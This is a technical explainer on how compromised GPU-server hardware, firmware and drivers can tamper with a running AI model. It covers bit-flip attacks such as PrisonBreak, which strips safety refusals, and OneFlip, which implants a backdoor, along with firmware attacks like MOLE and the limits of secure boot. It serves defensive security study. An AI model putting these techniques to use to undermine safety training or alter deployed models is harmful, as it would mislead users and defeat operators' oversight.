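# Compromised hardware, firmware and drivers in GPU servers: how they can change an AI model's behaviour, and what attestation can show

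## How a GPU server runs a model, and which parts can change its output

A large language model consists of weights (the numbers that training produced) and code that combines those numbers with an input to predict the next piece of text. Companies that offer such models run them on servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. A typical server has eight GPUs, two ordinary processors (CPUs), main memory, storage, network cards and a small management computer. Most of these parts run their own software, which comes from several companies.

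Whoever controls one of these parts may be able to change the model's output through runtime tampering, which means changing the model's weights, code or inputs while it is running and leaving the stored model file intact. Runtime tampering is an attack on integrity, the property that nobody without authority can change the data or the course of a computation. Confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data) and availability (the system keeps working) are separate properties. NVIDIA's prototype of protected memory for its Ampere GPUs, for example, could keep data secret but could not prevent changes to data or code. A thief who copies the weights harms their owner but does not change the model's answers. Theft threatens integrity only where the access that lets someone read the weights also lets them change the weights.

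### From prompt to token

Before any prompt arrives, a cluster scheduler such as Kubernetes, which assigns work to machines, picks a server for the model and starts a container there. A container packages a program with its libraries and settings, and the host's operating system keeps it separate from other containers. This one holds the serving program. vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, divides the work among several processes, according to its *Architecture Overview*: an API server that accepts requests, an engine core that decides which requests run next, and one worker for each GPU. A model split over four GPUs therefore runs as six processes.

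The API server receives the prompt as text, splits it into tokens (fragments of words that each have a number) and passes the numbers to the engine core. The engine core sends the request to the workers along with other requests. The workers run the tokens through the model's layers in a series of large matrix multiplications and compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The serving program picks one token, turns it back into text and streams it to the user. The cycle then repeats for the next token. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred cycles, which all use the same copy of the weights in GPU memory.

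The worker process does little arithmetic itself. It calls libraries for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs. One of them, cuBLAS, contains routines for matrix multiplication. The libraries call the driver, which has two parts. The user-mode driver is a closed-source library that runs inside the worker process with ordinary privileges. The kernel-mode driver is privileged software that runs on the host CPU and manages the GPU's memory, commands and isolation. NVIDIA published the kernel-mode driver's source code in 2022.

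The division of labour between the two halves of the driver affects who can interfere. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced it in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. The user-mode driver translates each call into hardware commands and writes them into a buffer. It adds the buffer's address and length to a queue, then writes to a "doorbell" register on the GPU, and the GPU fetches the commands. For speed, none of this passes through the operating system's kernel. But the kernel-mode driver has already made the doorbell and the other memory available to the program, and that step is enough to give it lasting control. Yan and colleagues modified the kernel-mode driver so that every write to the doorbell paused the program, which let them read the complete set of commands before the GPU received the signal. They only wanted performance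 data, so they left the commands unchanged, but an intruder with the same control over the driver could alter them.

The GPU also has small processors of its own. These run firmware, which is software stored on or loaded into a device's own processors, beneath the operating system. One of them, the GPU System Processor (GSP), initialises the GPU and manages its resources. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the GSP's firmware typically ships with releases of the kernel-mode driver. The driver passes the firmware to the GPU at start-up, and the GPU runs it only if NVIDIA's digital signature is valid, a procedure known as secure boot. A host administrator can therefore install another NVIDIA release, but not their own firmware.

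The last parts are the GPU's memory and its compute units. The memory holds the weights, the machine code of the library routines, and the numerical form of the prompt and the reply. A memory management unit on the GPU confines each program to its own region. It uses page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones, and the kernel-mode driver sets up these tables. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts a party as privileged on a GPU if it has powers equivalent to that driver's, such as access to any address in GPU memory.

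### The management controller, the network card and direct memory access

Two other computers are outside this chain of software but can access the server. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small always-on computer on the server board that administrators use to manage the server remotely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that the BMC is designed to install firmware, change boot settings and give remote users access to the server's screen and keyboard. It can do some of this even while the server is off. The BMC works independently of the host's operating system, and its firmware often comes from a third party. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one such firmware package, from the vendor American Megatrends (AMI), and confirmed in tests that an attacker who controlled the BMC could take control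 of the host.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, which sits between a server and the network. On NVIDIA's BlueField cards in DPU mode, according to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, all network traffic to the host flows through a virtual switch that the card's own processors control. The card can also access the host's memory. NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes a security tool that runs on the DPU, reads the memory of a chosen program on the host, and periodically compares that program's read-only pages with hashes taken while the host was in a safe state. Running an intrusion detector on the card makes sense because malware on the host does not automatically control the card. But an intruder who controls the card can see the same host memory and network traffic that the card can.

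The DPU's configuration determines who administers it. In the ordinary DPU mode, the host's administrator can update the card's firmware and change its mode. A "Zero Trust" setting removes these powers from the host and leaves the data centre's administrator in control of the card. This protects the card if the host is compromised, but it doesn't protect the host from a compromised card.

The DPU reads host memory by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write main memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes the usual sequence. A program requests a transfer, the kernel finds the physical memory pages behind the program's addresses and makes sure they are ready, the device's driver gives the device the list of pages, and the device moves the data. The GPUDirect RDMA technology extends this process to GPU memory, so a network card can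 read from and write to a GPU directly, with no intermediate copy in main memory. This makes communication between GPUs in different servers much faster.

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory each device can reach by DMA. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* (2024) describes three modes. In the default mode, each device has its own address space, and trying to reach an unmapped page causes a fault. In pass-through mode, the IOMMU does not translate device addresses, and the whole platform shares one address space. The third option is to turn the IOMMU off, which AMD advises against.

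Operators of fast AI servers have reasons to choose the weaker IOMMU settings. AMD recommends pass-through for its Instinct data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA, GPUDirect RDMA works only with the IOMMU off or in pass-through, because it depends on every device using the same physical addresses. An operator may have other barriers in place, but cannot assume that a DPU is confined just because the server has an IOMMU.

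A strict IOMMU does not block every attack either, because the GPU's driver has to share some host memory with the GPU to work with it. Lin and colleagues gained control of a GPU, wrote false values into these shared structures, and exploited errors in the driver to take over the host with the IOMMU enabled.

The table describes a server without GPU confidential computing, a mode that extends an encrypted virtual machine's isolation to the GPU and encrypts the traffic between them. "Yes" means whoever controls the part can both read and write. "Indirect" means they can do so by replacing or reconfiguring something else.

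| Part | Usual supplier | Who can update it | Weights | Code | Prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler | Open-source project or cloud provider | Cluster administrator | Indirect (choice of model file) | Indirect (choice of container) | Indirect |
| Container image | Operator, on public base images | Anyone with the right to publish the image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serving program | Open-source project or operator | Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
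| CUDA libraries | NVIDIA | Operator, usually through the container image | Yes | Yes | Yes, as numbers |
| User-mode driver | NVIDIA (closed source) | Host administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes, as numbers |
| Host operating system | Linux distributor or cloud provider | Host administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel-mode driver | NVIDIA (published source) | Host administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Host administrator, with NVIDIA-signed releases only | Yes | Yes | Yes, as numbers |
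| GPU memory and compute units | NVIDIA and memory makers | Nobody after manufacture | Yes | Yes | Yes, as numbers |
| BMC | Server maker, often with third-party firmware | Data-centre administrator | Indirect (through the host) | Indirect (through the host) | Indirect (through the host) |
| DPU | NVIDIA or another network vendor | Data-centre administrator; in ordinary DPU mode also the host administrator | Yes, where the IOMMU allows | Yes, where the IOMMU allows | Yes, for unencrypted traffic |

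These entries describe what an attacker could access, but a working attack takes more than access. Someone who can write anywhere in GPU memory still has to find out which bytes hold which weights, and which weights to change for a given effect.

### The stored file and the loaded copy

Operators usually verify a model by checking its file. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, and changing even one bit gives a different value. If the operator's hash matches the publisher's, the operator has the publisher's file. A digital signature over the file also confirms who published it. In a joint paper on models with published weights, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend signing for this purpose and advise organisations to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*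 (2026). Comparing a file with the publisher's original would catch a tampered copy like the one made by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which used a public dataset and one rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

A hash of the weights file covers only the bytes on disk at the moment of the check. When the serving program starts, it copies the weights from the file into GPU memory and computes every token from that copy. Changing the copy doesn't change the file, so hashing the file again would still give the correct value and wouldn't show whether the weights in use had been altered. Restarting the program reloads the clean file, which erases both the change and the evidence of it, but an attacker who still controls a lower layer can make the change again.

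Hashing the memory instead is difficult, because the loaded copy differs from the file even when nobody has interfered. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion parameters, or roughly 810 gigabytes of weights, is split across 16 GPUs, so each GPU loads about 50 gigabytes. The program may also quantise the weights while loading, i.e. store them with fewer bits each. The publisher's hash of the file therefore does not match the weights on any of the GPUs.

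Even correct weights in memory do not guarantee correct output, because the output also depends on the code and settings around them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three accidental infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of its model Claude in August and September 2025. A routing error sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs; it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. A faulty configuration made improbable tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in replies to English questions. A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The last two bugs arose on Google's TPU chips, but faulty code or settings can change a model's output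 on GPUs too. An attacker could also limit a deliberate change to a few topics, which would make general quality tests even less likely to catch it.

### Four attacker positions

How much of this an attacker can use depends on the access they start with. The weakest attacker is a co-tenant, who runs ordinary code on a GPU that other people also use, either in turns or at the same time. The driver and the GPU's page tables should keep co-tenants out of each other's memory. Lin and colleagues broke this separation by flipping bits in the memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud providers also rent out. They then altered a single branch instruction in the copy of cuBLAS in GPU memory, and the accuracy of the models that used it fell from as much as 80% to zero. The same access also let them read out a language model's weights. The attack required error-correcting code (ECC)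 to be off. ECC stores extra bits that allow memory to correct or detect some flipped bits. Lin and colleagues did not try the attack on the server GPUs with stacked high-bandwidth memory that run most large models.

In the normal mode, Gu and colleagues write, host administrators can freely read and change a GPU's control registers and memory through address windows that the GPU exposes to the CPU. An intruder with an administrator's rights can do the same. GPU confidential computing exists largely to block this access, and its threat model assumes a hostile host that may also use the BMC and install other GPU firmware. It does not guarantee availability, because whoever runs the host can always switch the machine off. Intruders who come in through the BMC or the DPU belong with these host-level attackers. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research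 shows* reported that the security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights from there on an NVIDIA platform with certain protections off.

An attack through a supplier happens before the operator receives the machine or the update. The attacker could be a chip designer, a firmware vendor, a maintainer of an open-source library, or an outsider who has broken into one of their build systems. Signature checks offer little help against a supplier who holds the signing key, because a signature confirms who released the software but not what it does. One supplier can also reach many operators at once. For example, the AMI firmware in which NVIDIA found the 18 vulnerabilities runs in servers across the industry. Those vulnerabilities were mistakes, and AMI worked on patches after they were reported, but a deliberate change would reach operators the same way.

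Data-centre technicians, hauliers, repair firms and intruders can all gain physical access to a server. They can remove a GPU, connect it to another machine, or attach equipment to the link between CPU and GPU. GPU confidential computing is designed to account for these attacks, which is why it encrypts data on the link. It does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

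## How small changes to weights alter what a model does

A model with 8 billion weights in a 16-bit format takes up 128 billion bits of memory. Researchers have flipped between one and a few dozen bits (turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse) in models of about this size and made them fail completely, give a chosen wrong answer or stop refusing harmful requests. Most single-bit flips have almost no effect. The effect depends on the bit's position within its weight and on what the model uses that weight for.

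### What one flipped bit does to a number

Large language models commonly run with weights in a 16-bit floating-point format, which works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent sets the size, and the remaining bits, the fraction, fill in the digits. The FP16 format has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. With E for the exponent field and F for the fraction field, both read as whole numbers, an ordinary FP16 weight equals

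± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

The weight 0.5 has E = 14 (01110 in binary) and F = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to E, giving 30 (11110), and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) use this example in *SBFA* and contrast it with flipping the lowest fraction bit, which only changes the weight to about 0.5005.

BF16, the other common 16-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, and its formula subtracts 127 instead of 15. In BF16, 0.5 has E = 126. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. The same flip would turn a weight of 1 into infinity and a weight of 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid result.

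A single bit flip can change a weight much less in INT8. This format stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a step size that many weights share. In the version that *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes, the step is the layer's largest absolute weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and INT8 stores 0.5 as 50 (00110010). The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives −78, which stands for −0.78. Flipping one bit of a stored weight in this layer can't change its value by more than 1.28.

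| Format | 0.5 after its top exponent bit flips (in INT8, its top bit) | 0.5 after its lowest bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| BF16 | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.5039 |
| INT8, step 0.01 | −0.78 | 0.51 |

Flips that are useful to an attacker often fall between these extremes. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit of a very small FP16 weight multiplies it by 256, so 0.005 becomes 1.28, which is large for a weight but not large enough to disrupt the model's calculations. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) searched for flips that would weaken a model's refusals. Of the bits they selected, 64% were in this position and 31.5% were in the highest exponent position.

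### Random damage and chosen changes

A single random bit flip usually has little effect. But one bit in 16 in a 16-bit format is a top exponent bit, so after 11 random flips in a BF16 model, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one weight has become enormous. A weight that large swamps the sum it belongs to, and later steps of the calculation spread the error. *BitHydra* reports that when bits were flipped throughout its test models, the output often collapsed to NaN after only a few flips and otherwise tended to contain garbled symbols and broken words, which users would notice quickly.

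A more ambitious attacker wants to change some answers and leave the rest alone, so they must find the right bits to change. The attacker writes the goal as a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The gradient gives how steeply the loss rises or falls when each weight changes a little. For a weight with gradient g, a change of Δw alters the loss by roughly g × Δw. Training uses the same calculation to adjust all the weights slightly, while the attacker uses it to find the few weights where a single jump in value has a large effect.

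Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan rank each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that one bit flip can make to it. They skip weights too insensitive to rank highly, so they had to calculate this score for only 15,569 of the 14.8 billion weights in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

The ranking is only a guide, because the approximation holds for small changes and a flip can change a weight by a very large amount. Attackers therefore try the best candidates on their own copy of the model and measure the effect. Coalson and colleagues found that two flips that each help the attacker may not help together, so they flip one bit, recalculate and search again. Finding 25 bits to flip in a model with 7 billion weights would have taken about 177 days on one NVIDIA A40 GPU, but they cut this to about 9 days by narrowing the search.

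An attacker can preserve a model's ordinary behaviour only by choosing bit flips that leave it intact. Coalson and colleagues rejected any flip that made the model noticeably worse at reproducing its normal answers to harmless prompts. Their attack lowered the models' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average. A simpler version that lacked this check and two other refinements lowered it by 15.5 points.

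### What a few flips have achieved

The easiest goal is to make a model useless. In the SBFA study, flipping one bit in each of seven open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, cut their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from between 53% and 77% to zero. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the models were no longer giving usable answers. These results are for BF16 weights, and the team only allowed flips that kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, so the damage did not require extremely large values. When the team could flip only INT8 weights, a single flip pushed accuracy below guessing in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took three to seven flips. Software that converts models to INT8 typically leaves some small components in a 16-bit format, and when the team could flip those too, one flip was enough every time.

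Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, looked for single bits that, when flipped, would cause a particular kind of failure (factual errors, poor reasoning or harmful content) in Qwen and DeepSeek models. They picked 15 bits and compared them with 15 random ones. The flips meant to cause harmful content did so in 91.2% of samples, and one model said humans should be exterminated. But these flips also reduced average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips, so an operator would probably soon notice that the model was broken.

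Controlling a model's answers more precisely takes more bit flips. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, made three open models with 8 to 14 billion weights give chosen wrong answers to two questions: who the first US president was, and which mountain is the highest. Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo after three flips in BF16 or four in INT8, and still solved over 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The other two models needed 7 to 14 flips. The models already rated these wrong answers as somewhat plausible. Forcing Qwen3-8B to say "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" instead took 32 flips, and its GSM8K score fell to 60%. The test covered only two fixed questions, so it remains unclear how many flips would distort a model's answers on a whole subject.

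PrisonBreak had a broader effect. Coalson and colleagues used it on ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and tested them with 159 harmful requests. Before the attack, the models complied with 9% of the requests on average. After 5 to 25 bit flips, they complied with 80% to 98%. Larger models were not clearly harder to attack. Llama 3 70B complied with 98% after 18 flips. Models with more elaborate safety training tended to need a few more flips, a small obstacle given the cost of that training.

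The team also tested a simple defence that forces every weight back into its layer's original range before each reply. On three models, it cut compliance from 87% to about 10%. An attacker who expected the defence and chose only flips that kept weights within that range raised compliance back to 70%.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that creates a backdoor by flipping a single bit. In the paper's worked example, the flip raises one weight of an image classifier from about 0.11 to 1.71, and accuracy falls only from 86.43% to 86.40%. The attacker then designs a faint pattern that strongly activates the input to that weight, and the classifier puts every image containing the pattern into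 the attacker's chosen category. The attack worked 99.6% of the time on average across four image datasets. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a 98.9% success rate on quantised image models. These rates do not carry over to language models, which build an answer token by token instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories.

The last goal is to make a model keep generating text, which wastes computing time and raises the bills of customers who pay by the token. A language model ends its reply by producing a special end token. BitHydra changes only the weights that score this token. The end token becomes less likely, while the relative odds of all other tokens stay the same, so the text remains mostly fluent even when it repeats itself or drifts off topic. With one to four bit flips in INT8, ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights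 reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on 90% to 100% of prompts. Before the attack, most averaged 200 to 400 tokens per reply. More random sampling weakened the effect. At the most random setting tested, the share of Llama 3 8B's replies that reached the limit dropped from 100% to 71%.

*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. The attack flips bits in the router to keep tokens away from experts that are active mainly when a reply is about to end. It used three bits per expert, or between 6 and 120 in total. The effect on reply length varied. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B wrote 177% to 556% more tokens when the attack covered 25 experts, but 9% to 37% more when it covered four. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's replies grew several hundredfold on some tasks, partly because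 the normal answer was only a word or two, but its text became gibberish when the attack covered 40 experts.

### What the attackers needed

In much of this work, the researchers edited a copy of the model in software and measured what it did. Only some of them also produced the bit flips in real memory chips, using Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly accesses neighbouring rows of memory.

| Attack | Where the flips took place | What the attacker needed |
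|---|---|---|
| *SBFA* | Software | The weights and some sample questions |
| Yan, Lu and colleagues | Software, plus a demonstration on a live machine | The model file, and a program running on the victim's machine |
| *TFL* | Main memory (DDR3) | The weights, and access to the same machine |
| *PrisonBreak* | GPU memory for five models, software for all ten | The weights, a shared GPU, and error correction switched off |
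| OneFlip | Main memory (DDR3 and DDR4) | The weights, a few ordinary images, and a program on the same machine |
| *BitHydra* | Software | The weights and a few sample prompts |
| *Groundhog* | Software | The weights and some sample texts |

Tests on real memory support the software results, within limits. PrisonBreak's test is the most relevant to AI servers because it changed weights in the memory of an RTX A6000 while the model was loaded. The team found only ten bits they could flip. They moved different weights onto two of those bits in turn, making 19 to 25 changes to each of five models, which then complied with 69% to 91% of harmful requests. The earlier GPUHammer attack on the same kind of GPU used untargeted flips and only degraded models. The TFL and OneFlip tests used ordinary main memory. The news article *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip*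 identifies OneFlip's modules as Samsung DDR3 and Hynix DDR4. Large models usually keep their working weights in GPU memory, so these two tests provide little evidence about them.

All seven attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker had the exact weights. This is realistic when a service runs a published model, but the weights of the leading proprietary models are secret. An attacker without the weights can instead choose which bits to flip using a related open model, then flip the same positions in the target. Coalson and colleagues tried this on four pairs of models. It worked well when the two models differed only in the last stage of safety training (70% compliance, against 87% for bits chosen on the target itself) and moderately when they shared only their architecture and initial training (49%). For the two less closely related pairs, compliance was 16% and 20%, barely above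 the 14% and 18% of the unmodified targets. The method would probably achieve little against a proprietary model trained from scratch, because no closely related open model exists.

*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that a grey-box attacker needs to know only the victim model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), not its weights. To choose which bits to flip, the attacker searches a public model with the same architecture, without using gradients. The search picks the layer that most changes the spread of the internal signals, then looks for large weights that receive strong signals. Flipping at most 24 bits, and sometimes just one, reduced INT8 and INT4 models to near-random answers or incoherent text.

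The experiments do not fully support the claim. Almalky and colleagues chose bits using one public set of questions, and the same flips also ruined the model's results on other tests, which shows that the weak spots do not depend on the task. But they searched and damaged a model with the same weights, so the results don't show that the positions carry over to a model with different weights, as an attack on a secret model requires. Steering the answers was also harder, because the attackers needed the test questions to push three models towards answer C in a multiple-choice test. Developers of leading proprietary models also generally do not publish the architecture in such detail.

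Keeping the weights secret therefore gives real protection against a stranger who shares a GPU and can only flip bits, at least if the stranger wants to make a subtle change. It protects much less against an intruder who can read the memory, because that intruder can copy the weights and run the search elsewhere. The search would need a lot of GPU memory for a very large model, since Almalky and colleagues estimate that gradients for a model with only 8 billion weights take about 68 gigabytes. Secret weights also don't protect the code that runs the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, disrupted neural networks by flipping a bit in that code, much as GPUBreach did with cuBLAS.

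### When the attacker can write freely

These studies change few bits because Rowhammer can flip only some of them. An attacker who finds ten flippable bits in a GPU's memory can change only those ten. An intruder who controls the host, the kernel-mode driver or, as in Eclypsium's demonstration, another processor with a path to the weights may be able to set them to any value.

Such an intruder can make every change that 25 flips can make, and many more, so the worst harm in the few-bit studies is a lower bound on what the intruder could do. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson and colleagues compared their bit flips with a known method that removes refusals by editing between 0.7 and 23.4 billion weights. That method reduced accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points on average, against 2.3 for the bit flips, because it could spread the change over many weights. Compliance was somewhat lower, at 80% against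 90%, but an intruder with free access could use either method or combine them.

They could also retrain a copy of the model elsewhere and write the result over the weights in memory. This could give the model any behaviour that retraining can teach, including a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's. Besides write access, the intruder needs the original weights or a good substitute, and has to quantise the new weights and split them across the GPUs in the same way as the serving program. The intruder may also have to replace many gigabytes while the model is answering requests. A small edit is faster and needs less preparation, so even an intruder with unlimited access might prefer one.

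## Firmware and hidden circuits inside the accelerator

An intruder who controlled a GPU's firmware could write freely to the weights, without having to flip bits. Security software on the host cannot inspect this firmware directly. The main protection is secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature at start-up.

### How a Hopper GPU starts

In NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, three small processors start in this order: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GSP and a security processor called SEC2. Some boards also have an external root of trust, a separate chip that starts before all three. An NVIDIA engineer gave this order in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* (2024), a thread on the company's developer forum.

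Gu and colleagues identify the external chip as a Microchip CEC1736 controller. It checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM, which is permanent code inside the GPU, also checks the signature, so an attacker who compromised only the external chip should not be able to load false FSP firmware. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the FSP finishes starting up before the host loads the GPU driver. The FSP's firmware must therefore already be on the board.

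The driver supplies the next two images. One is a small loader called the GSP First Mutable Code. The other is the GSP Resource Manager, the main firmware that runs the GPU. Gu and colleagues traced what happens to them on an H100:

1. The driver puts both images in ordinary host memory. It sends the FSP the loader's address, hash, public key and signature.
2. The FSP copies the loader and checks the signature. If it is valid, the loader starts.
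3. The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory and checks that as well.
4. The GSP starts running the main firmware.

The GPU checks the copy of the image that it is about to run, so a hostile host would gain nothing by swapping the image in its own memory just after a check. A hostile host could also sign its own firmware and send a matching public key in the first step. The FSP presumably prevents this by comparing the key with a value stored in the chip.

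The last stage is the least clear. According to the forum thread, the GSP starts SEC2, but this happens inside the GPU, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. NVIDIA's own accounts also conflict. In a 2023 talk, its engineers said the FSP switches on GPU confidential computing and performs attestation, but in its patents SEC2 does both. When a user asked how SEC2 works in another forum thread, *About CE and SEC2*, NVIDIA replied that it does not document the component further.

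The next generation, Blackwell, seems to start in much the same way. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell and later GPUs, and suggested that NVIDIA was moving early security checks to SEC2. But a patch by Hubbard, an NVIDIA engineer, for Nova, a newer Linux driver, starts both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs through the FSP (*Hopper/Blackwell: integrate FSP boot path into boot()*, 2026). Both can be right if SEC2 offers a second route that Nova does not use. The format of the driver's message to the FSP changed from version 1 on Hopper to version 2 on Blackwell, according to Hubbard's *Hopper/Blackwell: select FSP Chain of Trust version* (2026).

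### What malicious firmware could do

The table shows what an attacker could probably do with malicious firmware on each processor. These are inferences from the processors' known jobs.

| Processor | Its job | What malicious firmware there could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust | Checks the FSP's firmware | Stop the GPU from starting |
| FSP | Checks the GSP's loader | Approve altered GSP firmware, and so undermine every later stage |
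| GSP | Initialises the GPU and manages its memory | Read or change weights, code and prompts in GPU memory |
| SEC2 | In confidential computing, verifies commands, decrypts some incoming data and erases freed memory | Accept altered commands, change incoming data, or leave a previous user's data in memory |

The evidence is strongest for the GSP. In confidential-computing mode, the host's driver cannot reach protected GPU memory directly, so it relies on the GSP to move data in and out. Gu and colleagues recorded 453 such reads and 3,941 such writes over the life of one virtual machine. The GSP's legitimate firmware can therefore read and write protected memory, and malicious firmware in its place should be able to do the same. The test does not show whether the GSP can reach every address or search many gigabytes of weights quickly enough to make a precise change.

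Malicious GSP firmware would also be easier to remove than malicious FSP firmware. The driver supplies the GSP's firmware at each start-up, so a clean driver and a full reset should remove a malicious copy. FSP firmware is stored on the board, so a malicious copy could survive even a full reinstall of the operating system.

As of December 2026, there is no known public demonstration of malicious firmware running on a current data-centre GPU. This is only modest evidence of safety, because most of the code inside NVIDIA's GPUs is closed, and Gu and colleagues had to work out much of its behaviour from the driver's side. An attacker with a working method would have little reason to publish it.

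### MOLE: a GPU that did not check its firmware

Researchers have run malicious firmware on Arm's Mali, a different kind of GPU that is common in phones and small computers. A microcontroller in the Mali schedules the GPU's work, and the host's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *MOLE* that the GPU accepted their modified firmware because nothing checked a signature.

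They used this to attack trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas for code and data that even the operating system should not be able to read. In designs such as StrongBox, data travels to the GPU encrypted, and the system decrypts it only once it is in protected memory. The designers had kept the trusted computing base to about 5,000 lines of code by leaving out the microcontroller's firmware, which would have added about 60,000 more.

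Lu and colleagues first made the modified firmware write a marker value to ordinary memory, which confirmed that it was running. It then wrote the same value to protected memory without being blocked. They next set the firmware to act when a program submitted work to the GPU, so that it could wait for the data to be decrypted and then access it. Hasan (2025), summarising the attack in *FAARM*, reports that it copied out data at more than 40 megabytes per second and could alter the results of AI models. The attacker first needed control of the operating system's kernel, but a trusted execution environment is supposed to withstand an attacker who has that control.

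The attack would not work unchanged on an H100, because the FSP and the loader would reject the modified firmware. Lu and colleagues note that AMD does not allow modified firmware on the equivalent scheduler in its GPUs either. But MOLE shows how much depends on the signature check. The Mali designs protected memory from the operating system, but a processor inside the GPU could bypass that protection.

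The suppliers disagreed about who should fix the problem. Arm gives the firmware to chip makers, and some of them post it on GitHub. Arm said it would start providing checksums for images released outside its partner channel. Among the chip makers, Rockchip replied that users are responsible for telling official sources from malicious ones, while MediaTek thought Arm should provide a way to verify the firmware. Checksums would help a careful developer avoid a bad download, but they would not stop an intruder who already controls the kernel, since the GPU would still accept any firmware.

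Hasan's proposal, FAARM, adds the missing check. It uses the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm CPU, which is separate from the operating system. When the driver asks to load firmware, the monitor verifies the vendor's signature and compares the version number with the last one it accepted. It then copies the firmware into place and locks that memory so the driver cannot change it. Verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average, and locking took another 0.22. The total is less than 2% of a GPU's typical startup time, which Hasan puts at more than 100 milliseconds.

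FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 attempts to load outdated firmware. But Hasan ran the test as a software emulation on Google Colab, a cloud service for running code, not on a Mali GPU. The emulation kept its version counter in an ordinary file, whereas a real device would need tamper-resistant storage. The version rule accepts only a number higher than the last one, so it would reject the current firmware the next time the GPU started. This flaw is easy to fix, but a trial on a real device would probably have exposed it. FAARM offers no protection if an attacker takes over the secure monitor.

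### How signed firmware can still fail

Attackers can get around a signature check by exploiting a bug in genuine firmware, obtaining a signing key, or installing an old signed version with a known weakness.

The GPU verifies the firmware when it loads, but the firmware then keeps receiving commands from the host. If a bug makes it mishandle one of them, an attacker may be able to take control even though the signed image passes every check at start-up. The GSP has to handle many types of command correctly; Gu and colleagues found 1,588 that the driver can send to it. Confidential computing encrypts the contents of these commands, which keeps the rest of the host from forging them, but in the normal mode an intruder who controls the kernel-mode driver can send any command.

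A stolen key is worse in principle, because the attacker can sign their own new firmware. The keys taken in the best-known theft from NVIDIA were for signing Windows software, not firmware. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and then leaked data that included two expired certificates and their private keys. Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to make malware look like NVIDIA's own software.

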